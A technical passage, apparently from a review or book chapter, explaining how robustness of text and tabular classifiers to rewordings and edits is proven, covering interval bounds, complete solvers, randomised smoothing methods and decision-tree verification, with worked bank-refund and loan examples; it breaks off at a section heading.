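Suppose an invented system reads the complaint about the overdraft fee, and only two words may vary. "Charged" may become "billed", and "request" may become "want". To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding be a single number. The first word has x₁ = 0 for "charged" and 1 for "billed", and the second has x₂ = 0 for "request" and 1 for "want". The network computes

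h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The score for a refund is h₁ + 0.3, the score for no refund is h₂, and the system pays if the refund score is higher.

| Wording | Refund score | No-refund score | Refund's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| charged, request | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| billed, request | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| charged, want | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| billed, want | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

All four wordings get the refund, so full enumeration proves that the system is robust on this set. The interval calculation starts from a box in which x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, so x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The refund score is therefore at least 0.3 and the no-refund score at most 1. These bounds allow the refund's lead to be as low as 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the interval calculation fails to prove robustness.

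The proof fails because it combines the lowest refund score, which comes from "charged, request", with the highest no-refund score, which comes from "billed, request". No single wording produces both. Each further layer can add more impossible combinations, so the limits on the scores tend to widen with depth.

Enumeration is better for four texts, but the interval calculation takes only about as long as running the network twice, however large the set is.

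### Linear relaxation and complete solvers

Linear relaxation gives tighter limits because it records how each unit depends on the input, not just the unit's range. If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, its graph has a bend, and the method encloses the graph between straight lines. The output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, because the sum is never negative. For h₂, l is −1 and u is 1, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The refund's lead is therefore at least

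x₁ + x₂ + 0.3 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2.

The smallest value of this expression in the box is −0.2, which is closer to the true minimum than −0.7 but still doesn't prove that the classifier's output stays the same.

Complete solvers remove the remaining slack by handling the two halves of a ReLU separately. Branch and bound picks a ReLU whose input may have either sign and calculates new limits for each case. If x₁ is at least x₂, the refund's lead is 2x₂ + 0.3. If x₁ is at most x₂, the lead is x₁ + x₂ + 0.3. Neither can fall below 0.3, so the proof succeeds, and the limit matches the one found by enumeration. Marabou, also a complete solver, writes the network as a set of linear constraints with a choice between two cases at each ReLU, then searches for an input that satisfies the constraints and receives the wrong class. If none exists, the system is robust on the region.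 However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input may have either sign.

### Typos and synonyms in 2019

Two groups applied interval bounds to text classifiers in 2019. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports that Jia and colleagues enclosed the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a box, much as in the example above. Together, these boxes allow every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues wanted to prove robustness to a limited number of replacements, and this region is much too large for that.

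The method starts with all the texts that differ from the original by one replacement. These and the original form the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in many dimensions. To allow δ replacements, the method moves each of the other corners δ times as far from the original. The enlarged shape contains every text with up to δ replacements. For instance, with δ = 2, if one replacement moves the original vector x by a and another by b, the text with both changes lies at x + a + b, halfway between the corners x + 2a and x + 2b.

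The number of corners doesn't grow with δ. The verifier runs each corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of every unit, and uses ordinary interval bounds for the remaining layers.

When Huang and colleagues applied this to normally trained networks, the limits were too wide to prove much. They therefore included the limits in training. Their loss is

κ · (error on the original text) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case scores),

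where the worst-case scores are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others. During training, κ falls from 1 to 0.25, so the network first learns the task and then learns to keep its limits narrow.

The next table gives the results for a classifier that reads short film reviews letter by letter, with up to three typos added to each review. The search method is HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacements. The last column comes from running the classifier on every variation, up to 1.4 million per review.

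| Training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy after the search | Correct on every variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With typos found by the search | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training against the HotFlip search produced a model that withstood the search, but its predictions could still be changed on most reviews. In one case that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction positive. Training that used the bounds eliminated nearly all such failures but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points.

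The benefit was much smaller for synonyms. With up to three replacements, the model trained with bounds was right on every variation for 76.5% of reviews, compared with 74.6% for the model trained against the search. The model trained with bounds was less accurate on unchanged reviews, at 81.7% compared with 85.0%. The largest synonym set contained only 5,136 texts, so a tester could have run the classifier on all of them.

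The choice of embeddings also affects how much a verifier can prove. Ordinary embeddings can place synonyms far apart, which makes the region large. Huang and colleagues tried embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer and push antonyms apart. Verification then succeeded on up to 33.2% more examples, even for a model with ordinary training. But all their networks were shallow, and they expected the limits to widen with more layers.

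### The embedding gap

A region can also include embeddings that belong to no word, which is a problem no solver can fix. Suppose the refund's lead in the example were |x₁ − 0.5| − 0.2, which a network with two ReLUs can compute. The lead is 0.3 for both "charged" and "billed", so replacing one with the other doesn't change the output. Halfway between them, at x₁ = 0.5, the lead is −0.2. A complete solver will correctly report that the region contains a failure, even though no word has that embedding.

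The embedding gap is wider for paraphrases of whole sentences, because there is no list of permitted words to build the region from. Casadio and colleagues measured its effect on two data sets. R-U-A-Robot contains questions such as "Are you a robot?" and other sentences a chatbot might receive, and Medical contains medical and non-medical queries. An existing encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence as input and predicts whether the sentence belongs to the class of interest.

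They first drew a cube around the embedding of each sentence in that class and tried to prove that the classifier's output stayed the same throughout the cube. They also generated rewordings automatically and counted how many had embeddings inside at least one cube. The proofs in this table come from ERAN, a verifier that uses linear relaxation.

| Region | R-U-A-Robot: regions verified | R-U-A-Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: regions verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
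|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around word edits | 1.80% | 47.67% | – | – |
| Box around paraphrases | – | – | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have the best verification scores but almost no practical value. On the Medical dataset, they contain only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Larger cubes contain far more, but ERAN can verify hardly any of these cubes. A verification score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many real rewordings the regions contain.

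The boxes in the last two rows follow the data more closely. For each sentence, Casadio and colleagues generated several edited versions, embedded them, and drew a box around the points, rotated to fit tightly. On Medical, the edits were paraphrases from the language model Polyjuice. These boxes held about the same share of rewordings as the larger cubes, but ERAN verified ten times as many. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the rewordings used to measure coverage included the same kinds of edits used to build them.

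### Better solvers and better training

Part of the boxes' advantage over the larger cubes came from ERAN's loose limits. When Casadio and colleagues repeated the proofs with Marabou, the share of Medical boxes verified rose from 50.09% to 61.57%, while the share of larger cubes verified rose from 5.00% to 37.96%. On R-U-A-Robot, Marabou verified 11.69% of the word-edit boxes and ERAN verified 1.80%.

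Training made a bigger difference. At each step, a gradient search looked for the point in each region where the classifier did worst, and the classifier then learned to handle that point correctly. The points don't have to correspond to sentences, because the proof has to cover the whole region. The table gives the share of boxes that Marabou verified for sentences with repeated letters, such as "Arre you a robot?"

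| Training | R-U-A-Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.46% | 66.83% |
| With sentences containing character edits | 15.50% | 42.47% |
| With worst points in cubes of half-width 0.05 | 32.83% | 80.21% |
| With worst points in boxes around character edits | 45.87% | 77.98% |
| With worst points in boxes around paraphrases | – | 83.48% |

Adding edited sentences to the training data lowered the Medical score considerably, while every method that used worst points raised it. Plain cubes came within about three points of the best result, so most of that gain didn't depend on how the region was drawn. On R-U-A-Robot, boxes around real edits did clearly better than cubes. No method that used worst points reduced test accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

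Casadio and colleagues also compared several verifiers on the Medical classifier trained with paraphrase boxes. αβ-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, verified 88.41% of the boxes, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. These results contradict the paper's literature review, which says that Marabou verifies more than αβ-CROWN. Both verifiers are sound and complete, so they must reach the same result given enough time, and Marabou presumably ran out of time on some boxes.

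### What the proof leaves out

These proofs cover only the classifier. It has roughly 4,200 parameters, while the smallest encoder in the study has 22 million.

There is no proof that the encoder will place a new rewording inside the verified box. A bank could embed a particular complaint to check whether it falls inside, but running the classifier on that complaint would show the output directly, without a proof. To cover all rewordings in advance, the verifier would also have to bound the encoder's output.

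In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the rewordings inside verified boxes. With their best training method, these boxes contained 21.65% of rewordings on R-U-A-Robot and 70.6% on Medical, close to the shares of boxes verified (21.89% and 73.47%). The counted rewordings appear to be the ones used to construct the boxes, which would explain the match. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how many real users' wordings the verified boxes would contain.

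A box can also enclose sentences that should get a different output. The word edits for R-U-A-Robot include negation, which turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" This is harmless for a system that only has to recognise questions about its identity, but not for the bank's system, because a negation can change a protected fact. Casadio and colleagues say they left negation out for Medical because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", but a footnote lists it among the edits used to measure coverage for that dataset.

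Paraphrases may also fail to keep the right label. Two annotators checked 50 paraphrases that the language model Vicuna generated from R-U-A-Robot sentences. One judged that only 78% clearly kept the right label, and the other judged that only 70% did.

Casadio and colleagues call it an embedding error when a box contains a sentence from the other class. They found such errors in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes on R-U-A-Robot and in none on Medical. One such sentence was "You a chump". If the box is verified, the classifier will classify that insult as a question about its identity. The count includes only the sentences they tried, so the true number may be higher.

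### How large a transformer can be

Most current encoders and language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the others. The largest transformers with deterministic proofs in Casadio and colleagues' survey have about a million parameters, far fewer than even the 22-million-parameter encoder in their own study. Those proofs date from 2020 and 2021 and cover balls around word embeddings.

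Casadio and colleagues report that interval bounds usually prove nothing useful for networks with more than about ten layers. Attention loosens the bounds further because it multiplies uncertain quantities, which compounds their errors. Linear relaxation and related methods give tighter bounds but need more computation. As of early 2025, αβ-CROWN could handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, mainly convolutional ones. The base version of BERT, an older text encoder, has 110 million parameters, and current language models have billions.

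Casadio and colleagues therefore suggest putting a small verified classifier in front of a large language model. It could send medical questions to a rule-based system, for example. The proof would then cover part of the decision to redirect a question, but not the language model's answers.

They also supplied the first text benchmark for an annual competition between verifiers. The queries have not been easy for every tool. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists times from only two tools for one query, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times from three of seven for another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still used the 2024 benchmark, and nearly every tool finished one of the queries within four seconds.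 These times don't measure progress because they are for different queries.

### Edit distance without a box

Interval bounds, which enclose the allowed inputs in a box, don't work for edit distance. They need an input of fixed length, and an insertion changes the length. Even with only replacements, if any character can replace any other, the box has to contain the whole alphabet at each position, so it contains every text of that length.

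LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, instead limits how much one edit can change the scores. Let g(x) be the winning class's lead over another class, and let d(x, x′) be the edit distance, counted here in characters instead of words. The method finds a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′) for all texts x and x′.

The certified radius is the smallest value of g(x)/G across the competing classes, rounded down, where g(x) is the predicted class's lead over a competing class and G is the most that one edit can reduce that lead. If the smallest ratio comes from a lead of 2.4 and a G of 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.4, so they can't change the decision.

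The method finds G by multiplying together a limit for each layer. One edit can change the sequence of character embeddings by at most the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer combines a fixed number of neighbouring characters, so an edit affects only a few of its outputs, and the layer's weights limit the total change. During training, the method divides each layer by its limit, which keeps G at or below 1.

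Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. Their most accurate model there classified 74.80% of the original texts correctly.

| Method | Verified at distance 1 | Average time | Verified at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running every variation | 62.07% | 29 seconds | Too slow |
| Interval bounds, adapted for insertions | 29.10% | 32 seconds | Not possible |
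| LipsLev | 38.80% | 0.01 seconds | 13.93% |

A bank that can spend half a minute per text should test every variation at distance 1, because this gives the exact answer. LipsLev is useful when there are too many texts for that, or when more than one edit is possible. At distance 2, a search left 46.47% of texts correctly classified, so worst-case robustness is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

Longer texts were easier to verify, probably because one character matters less in them. In a test on only 50 long news articles, LipsLev verified 75.33% at distance 2, close to the 79.33% for which the search found no change in output.

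The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. On film reviews, ordinary training gave 86 to 89% accuracy, while keeping G at 1 gave 63 to 67%. Always choosing the more common class would have given about 56%. The certificate also has the weakness of edit distance described earlier, since a radius of 1 requires the system to treat "$35" and "$350" alike.

LipsLev covers only convolutional models, and the experiments used a single convolutional layer. Transformers usually read text as tokens (groups of characters), and one typo can change how the text divides into tokens. Transformers without a tokenizer tend to do badly on character-level tasks. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a developer would have to change the model or find a Lipschitz bound that holds only near a given text.

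## Certifying text classifiers by voting over randomly altered inputs

Layer-by-layer proofs fail on large transformers, but a tester can obtain a certificate without examining the layers. A smoothed model makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one with an ordinary classifier (the base model), and returns the most common answer. If two inputs usually produce the same altered copies, they must receive similar votes, however the base model works.

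### Randomised smoothing on images

For images, the alteration is Gaussian noise, a small random number added to every pixel. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the winning class's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's share. In the standard result, which Zhang and colleagues restate in the Text-CRS paper, the vote can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the change to the picture is below

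R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, R is 1.28σ. More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed model that Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, cite classified 71% of test images correctly under every change of length up to 127/255. That is enough to move one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

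The formula uses only the noise level and the base model's votes, so a tester only has to send inputs and read the answers, even with a hosted model. Classifiers with ordinary training tend to do badly on noisy inputs, so developers usually train the base model on altered copies of the training data. A bank that can only query a model can't retrain it this way, but it can still get a valid certificate, though the radius may be small.

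The tester can't compute the vote shares exactly, so they estimate them from two batches of altered copies. They take the class with the most votes in the first batch as the winner, then use the second batch to calculate a lower bound on its share by the Clopper–Pearson method described earlier. If the classifier votes for a refund on 3,830 of 4,000 copies in the second batch, the bound at 95% confidence is about 95.2%. If the bound is below 50%, the procedure abstains.

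Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, because words aren't numbers. One can add it to a word's embedding, but the certified radius is then a distance between vectors, which brings back the embedding gap. Most methods for text alter the words themselves instead.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word two lists. The first contains the synonyms that the certificate has to cover. The second is usually longer, and each random copy of the text replaces every word with a random member of that word's second list.

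"Charged" and "billed" have overlapping second lists, so both often turn into the same word. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's second list and that of any of its permitted synonyms, as a share of the list. One can pair the copies of the original and the reworded text so that they agree at this word with a probability of at least q. They then agree at every word with a probability of at least q₁q₂…qₙ, and whenever they do, the base model gives both the same answer. No class's share of the votes can therefore change by more than

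Δ = 1 − q₁q₂…qₙ.

The winner could lose Δ and the runner-up could gain it, so the certificate holds if the winner leads by more than 2Δ. Suppose five words of the example complaint may vary. If each has an overlap of 0.98, Δ is about 0.10 and the refund needs a lead of 19 percentage points. At an overlap of 0.9, the required lead rises to 82 points.

Longer second lists overlap more but make the altered copies harder to classify. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off on film reviews with a small convolutional network. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certificate.

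| Words in the second list | Accuracy on unchanged reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The best of the 2019 interval methods reached 79.74% on the same reviews. SAFER also works with BERT, which those methods couldn't handle, and certified 87.35% of reviews with it. A search with TextFooler had reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon product reviews, SAFER certified only 24.92% with the convolutional network, compared with 14.00% for the best interval method. These certificates have no radius because they allow every word to change to any of its listed synonyms at the same time.

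### Masking, shuffling and noisy embeddings

RanMASK, a 2021 method used as the comparison in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), masks most of the words in each copy of a text with a blank marker. If an attacker has replaced r words of an n-word text and each copy shows only s words, the probability that all r replaced words are hidden is C(n − r, s)/C(n, s). A copy that hides them all looks the same as one made from the original. For a 20-word text with two words showing and five replaced, this probability is 105/190, or 55.3%. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 44.7 percentage points, so a share of 95% stays just above half and the certified radius is 5. The certificate covers only word replacements.

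Text-CRS has separate certificates for synonym substitution, word reordering, insertion and deletion. For substitution, it randomly replaces words with synonyms, choosing close synonyms more often than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles the words. For insertion, it shuffles the words and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. For deletion, it shuffles the words and blanks some out.

Its synonym radius adds up ranks rather than counting changed words, so replacing a word with its fourth-closest synonym uses up 4. Zhang and colleagues explain that a radius of 200 lets every word of a 50-word text change to any of its four closest synonyms. The reordering radius adds up how many places each word moves, and it can't exceed the length of the model's input. If that length is 20 words, exactly the length of the example complaint, the radius can be at most 20. Swapping the complaint's two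 sentences moves 16 words by 4 places and 4 words by 16 places, a total of 128, so no reordering certificate can cover the swap.

With BERT and the lightest noise, Text-CRS certified 89.6% of film reviews against synonym substitution, 92.2% against reordering, 90.8% against insertion and 91.4% against deletion. These figures are given without a minimum radius, and the one for reordering is higher than the undefended model's accuracy of 91.5%, so they probably count certificates of any size. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. Huang and colleagues converted the insertion and deletion certificates into numbers of edits. Deleting the first word of a full 20-word input moves the other 19 words by one place each and the resulting blank by 19, a total of 38, but the reordering radius can be at most 20. The deletion certificate therefore doesn't cover even one arbitrary deletion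 in a full input of more than two words. The insertion certificate doesn't cover even one arbitrary insertion in an input of any length, because the permitted change to the embeddings is smaller than the distance between the two most dissimilar words.

### Why random deletion gives an edit-distance certificate

RS-Del deletes each word of a text (or each byte of a program file) independently with probability p. Its certificate covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions, even though RS-Del itself only deletes.

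Let x be the example complaint, and let x′ be the same text with "want" instead of "request". Let c be the text they have in common, which is everything except that word. Let μ, s and μ′ be the shares of votes for a refund at x, c and x′.

1. With probability p, random deletion removes "request" from x, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of c. The rest of the time, at most every copy votes for a refund. So μ ≤ p·s + (1 − p), which gives p·s ≥ μ − 1 + p.
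2. With probability p, random deletion removes "want" from x′, again leaving a random copy of c. The rest of the time, at worst no copy votes for a refund. So μ′ ≥ p·s, and therefore μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + p.

If r words differ, the deletion has to remove all r of them, which happens with probability pʳ. The bound becomes

μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ.

Deleting a word takes only the first step, and inserting a word takes only the second. Neither can lower the share more than a replacement can, so the bound covers any mix of up to r edits. In practice, μ is the lower confidence bound on the share.

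With two possible decisions, the winner keeps its majority as long as μ − 1 + pʳ is above 0.5. If μ is 0.95, pʳ has to be above 0.55. For p = 0.9, pʳ is 0.590 after five edits and 0.531 after six, so the certified radius is 5. For p = 0.5, pʳ is 0.5 after one edit, so the radius is 0. CERT-ED extends the certificate to more than two classes by requiring the winner to lead the runner-up by more than 2(1 − pʳ).

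| Share of words deleted | Words left of 20, on average | Radius at μ = 0.95 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 59 | 68 |

The last column applies when practically every copy votes the same way. In the RS-Del tests on malware, the median radii at deletion rates of 90, 95, 97 and 99% were 6, 13, 22 and 68 bytes, each the largest possible at that rate. A better classifier therefore wouldn't have raised the radius for at least half of the files.

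Moving the threshold in RS-Del can also favour one decision. Suppose the bank pays whenever at least 30% of the copies vote for a refund. At μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, a refund then has a radius of 9 instead of 5, while a refusal with the same share of votes has a radius of 2. Huang and colleagues moved the threshold to raise the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, at the same overall accuracy.

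Short texts have a further limit, not shown in the table. When p is 0.9, about 12% of the copies of a 20-word complaint contain no words at all. The base model has to give every empty text the same answer. If that answer is a refusal, the refund's share of the votes can't exceed 88%, and the radius is at most 4. Raising p increases the radius for a given vote share but also produces more empty copies, and in this case no deletion rate gives a 20-word complaint a radius above 4.

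### What the votes cost

At a deletion rate of 90%, the base model might receive only "March credit" from the example complaint, which is too little to decide a refund. Huang and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as the deletion rate rises, using a RoBERTa classifier (a relative of BERT) trained on texts with deleted words. Each entry gives the accuracy on unchanged texts and then the median certified radius in words.

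| Share of words deleted | Film reviews (231 words on average) | Spam (228 words) | Short news items (38 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3%, radius 0 | 98.2%, radius 0 | 94.8%, radius 0 |
| 80% | 89.6%, radius 1 | 97.8%, radius 3 | 93.3%, radius 2 |
| 90% | 88.3%, radius 2 | 97.8%, radius 6 | 91.7%, radius 3 |
| 95% | 85.6%, radius 3 | 97.8%, radius 10 | 87.8%, radius 3 |
| 99% | 68.0%, radius 6 | 84.2%, radius 25 | 25.1%, radius 0 |

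Spam has signs of spam throughout, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise it. The verdict of a film review may depend on a few words, and its certified radius is much smaller than that of spam, although the texts are about as long. The short news items have too few words for a large radius. A complaint whose outcome depends on one clause about an account balance is probably closer to the film reviews than to spam. With 90% of the words masked or deleted, masking was slightly better than deletion on the short news items and slightly worse on the film reviews. With 95% masked, the model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

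Program files are long enough to be classified with far more of their content deleted. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the MalConv malware detector classified 96.5% of one collection correctly, compared with 98.9% for the undefended detector. Its certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. On a second collection, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

Smoothing also helps against actual attacks, which find fewer failures than the certificate must allow for in the worst case. TextFooler reduced the undefended RoBERTa model's accuracy on film reviews from 94.8% to 8.0%. With smoothing at 90% deletion, accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 54.0%.

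The vote needs many calls to the base model. CERT-ED used 1,000 copies to decide each text and 4,000 more to find the radius, which took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text on one graphics processor. Text-CRS used about 100,000 copies, for 99.9% confidence instead of 95%. A bank could compute the certificates once, during testing, but it would need a vote for every decision it made. At 1,000 copies each, 10,000 complaints a day would take ten million calls. Deletion shortens the copies, and CERT-ED ran 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as masking.

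All these results date from 2020 to 2024, and the base models are small by current standards.

### Which model the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so it does not cover a decision the bank makes by running the base model once on the full complaint.

Even the smoothed model can give a wrong answer inside its certified radius, because the certificate applies to the exact vote over all possible copies, and the bank can only sample those copies. In the worked example, five edits can lower the refund's true share to 54%. A vote over 1,000 copies would then give the wrong answer about 0.5% of the time, and a vote over 100 copies about 18% of the time.

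The confidence level is a separate source of error. At 95%, the procedure may overstate the winner's share for up to 50 of 1,000 complaints. Many of these errors would not change the radius, because it is a whole number. At the 99.9% used for Text-CRS, the limit is one in 1,000.

### Edits that deserve a different decision

Edit distance has the same weakness here as before, since a single edit can reverse a fact. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat".

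Deletion makes this unavoidable for most complaints. At p = 0.9, a "not" inserted before "in credit" remains in a tenth of the copies, so the refund keeps at least nine-tenths of its share of the votes. Any complaint with a share above 55.6% will still get its refund after the customer admits that the account was overdrawn. Better training can't change this, because it follows from the deletion rate alone. The CERT-ED paper acknowledges that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, such as sentiment analysis. It contrasts these with fake news detection, where the evidence is usually spread over the whole article.

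One response is to certify only synonym substitutions, as SAFER does. These substitutions can't insert "not", and Ye and colleagues adjusted the embeddings behind the synonym lists to keep antonyms apart. An automatic rule still chose the synonyms, so a bank would have to check the lists for its own vocabulary. Synonym certificates also cover fewer rewordings, since they exclude an added "please", a dropped "although" and any change of sentence structure.

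Certificates based on edit distance also cover few real paraphrases. The earlier paraphrase that begins "My account was in credit on 3 March" is at least 11 word edits from the example complaint, but the complaint's certified radius under deletion can't exceed 4.

The proof only requires that random deletion can remove the words that differ between the original and edited texts. The smoothed model could therefore always keep negations, numbers and other words on a protected list, and delete only from the rest. The certificate would then cover only edits to unprotected words, but the copies would retain more of the facts. The list would have to include every word that can reverse a claim, such as "never" and "without", and someone would have to test the resulting model's accuracy.

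### Large language models and filtered inputs

Smoothing needs only queries, so it is one of the few certification methods that anyone can attempt on a hosted language model. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model, using a four-step method.

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. A program makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet (a large dictionary of word relations) and from embeddings.
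3. A filter groups the copies by meaning and discards those outside the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies the remaining copies, and their votes determine the radius.

CluCERT's average radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Masking reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts. Without the filter in step 3, CluCERT's averages were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain over masking.

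These radii apply to the shortened text, which the paper presents as an advantage because the guarantee then concerns the core meaning. But a customer edits the original, and one added word could lead the language model to keep "March" and "overdraft" instead of "credit" and "refund", changing two words of the shortened text. Certifying the original would require a limit on how much each edit can change the selection, and none of the paper's theorems provides one.

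The certificate for the shortened text is doubtful too. Its proof follows the one for masking and depends on two texts producing identical copies whenever the words that differ are hidden. They do if the program fills each gap using only the visible words. But a WordNet synonym lookup uses the hidden word, and "charged" and "billed" may have different synonyms, so the copies can differ even when both words are hidden.

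Another problem is that discarding copies changes the winner's share of the vote. If 600 copies vote for the winner and 400 against, and the filter removes 300 of the 400, the winner's share rises from 60% to 86%. The proof limits how much an edit to the text can change the unfiltered share. That limit may not hold for the filtered share, because the filter may keep quite different copies of the edited text. Wang and colleagues prove that a higher share gives a larger radius, but this doesn't show whether the filtered share is the right one to use.

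The method also reduces the assumed effect of an edit by a factor γ, set to the winner's share of the votes. This assumes that copies showing an edited word vote like the average copy. An attacker would pick the words that matter most, and copies showing those words probably favour the winner more than average. In that case γ is too small and the radius too large. Without a correction for these problems, the averages are better read as estimates of stability than as certificates.

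The mathematics problems raise the same difficulty as the word "not". CluCERT defines its radius over all replacements, not just synonyms, so a radius of 1 includes changing "5 apples" to "6 apples", which usually changes the right answer.

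## Proving robustness for decision trees and networks on tabular data

Proofs about text tend to cover either vectors that match no sentence or edits that reverse a fact. Tables avoid most of these problems. A loan application may have only about a dozen columns, and a tester can set a limit for each in its own units, such as an income within 50 of the recorded figure. A real applicant could have nearly any value inside the limits. The main exceptions are rows that break a domain constraint, and a proof can exclude those.

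The models are often simpler too. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that the financial sector particularly uses decision tree ensembles, which combine the scores of many trees. Each tree only checks whether column values lie above or below fixed thresholds, so all rows between the same thresholds get the same score. An ensemble therefore has finitely many possible outputs, even if a column such as income can take any value.

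### One-split trees and the loan row

A tree with a single split, or stump, reads one column and returns one of two scores. Grouping the stumps by column gives the total score as

f(x) = F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + … + Fₘ(xₘ).

If every column may vary independently within its own limits, the lowest possible total is the sum of the lowest values of F₁, F₂ and so on. The verifier finds each of these minimums by trying one value from every interval between thresholds. The sum is exact because some row within these limits has the worst value in every column at once. Interval bounds for neural networks are usually too loose.

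But that row may be impossible. The earlier applicant has 4 open accounts out of 5, and each count may move by one. Suppose a system adds 0.3 to the score for at most 4 open accounts and subtracts 0.3 for more. It also adds 0.3 for at least 5 accounts in total and subtracts 0.3 for fewer. The applicant's income adds 0.2, and the system approves if the total score is positive.

| | 4 in total | 5 in total | 6 in total |
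|---|---|---|---|
| 3 open | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 open | 0.2 | 0.8 (original) | 0.8 |
| 5 open | −0.4 (invalid) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum of the column minima is −0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the box proof fails. But only an applicant with 5 open accounts out of 4 gets that score, which is impossible. Every valid variation scores at least 0.2, so the decision is robust.

A refusal needs both penalties, which means at least 5 open accounts and at most 4 accounts in total. This is impossible because open accounts can't exceed total accounts, so the proof doesn't require listing the rows. The same argument works for changes of any size, so at this income the system approves every valid combination of the two counts.

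A solver that treats the counts as continuous may still report a failure. For example, an applicant with 4.5 open accounts out of 4.8 satisfies the rule, has more than 4 open accounts and fewer than 5 in total, and scores −0.4. To exclude this failure, the solver needs a constraint that the counts are whole numbers, in addition to the rule. Alternatively, the program can store both thresholds as 4.5, which changes no decision for whole numbers.

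### Why deeper trees are harder

A deeper tree combines conditions on several columns, so the worst leaf of one tree may be incompatible with the worst leaf of another. For example, one leaf might require an income below 30,000 and another an income above 50,000. Adding the values of each tree's worst leaf still gives a valid lower bound, but it may be much too low. Checking every combination is impractical for large ensembles, since K trees with n leaves each have up to nᴷ combinations.

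No fast method is likely to work for every tree ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed this using 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". They build one tree per condition. With 13 conditions, for example, each tree scores 1 if the row meets its condition and −13 if it doesn't. The total is positive only if the row meets all 13, because one failure brings it to −1 or less. A fast way to find a row with a positive score would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

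### The ensemble as a mixed-integer program

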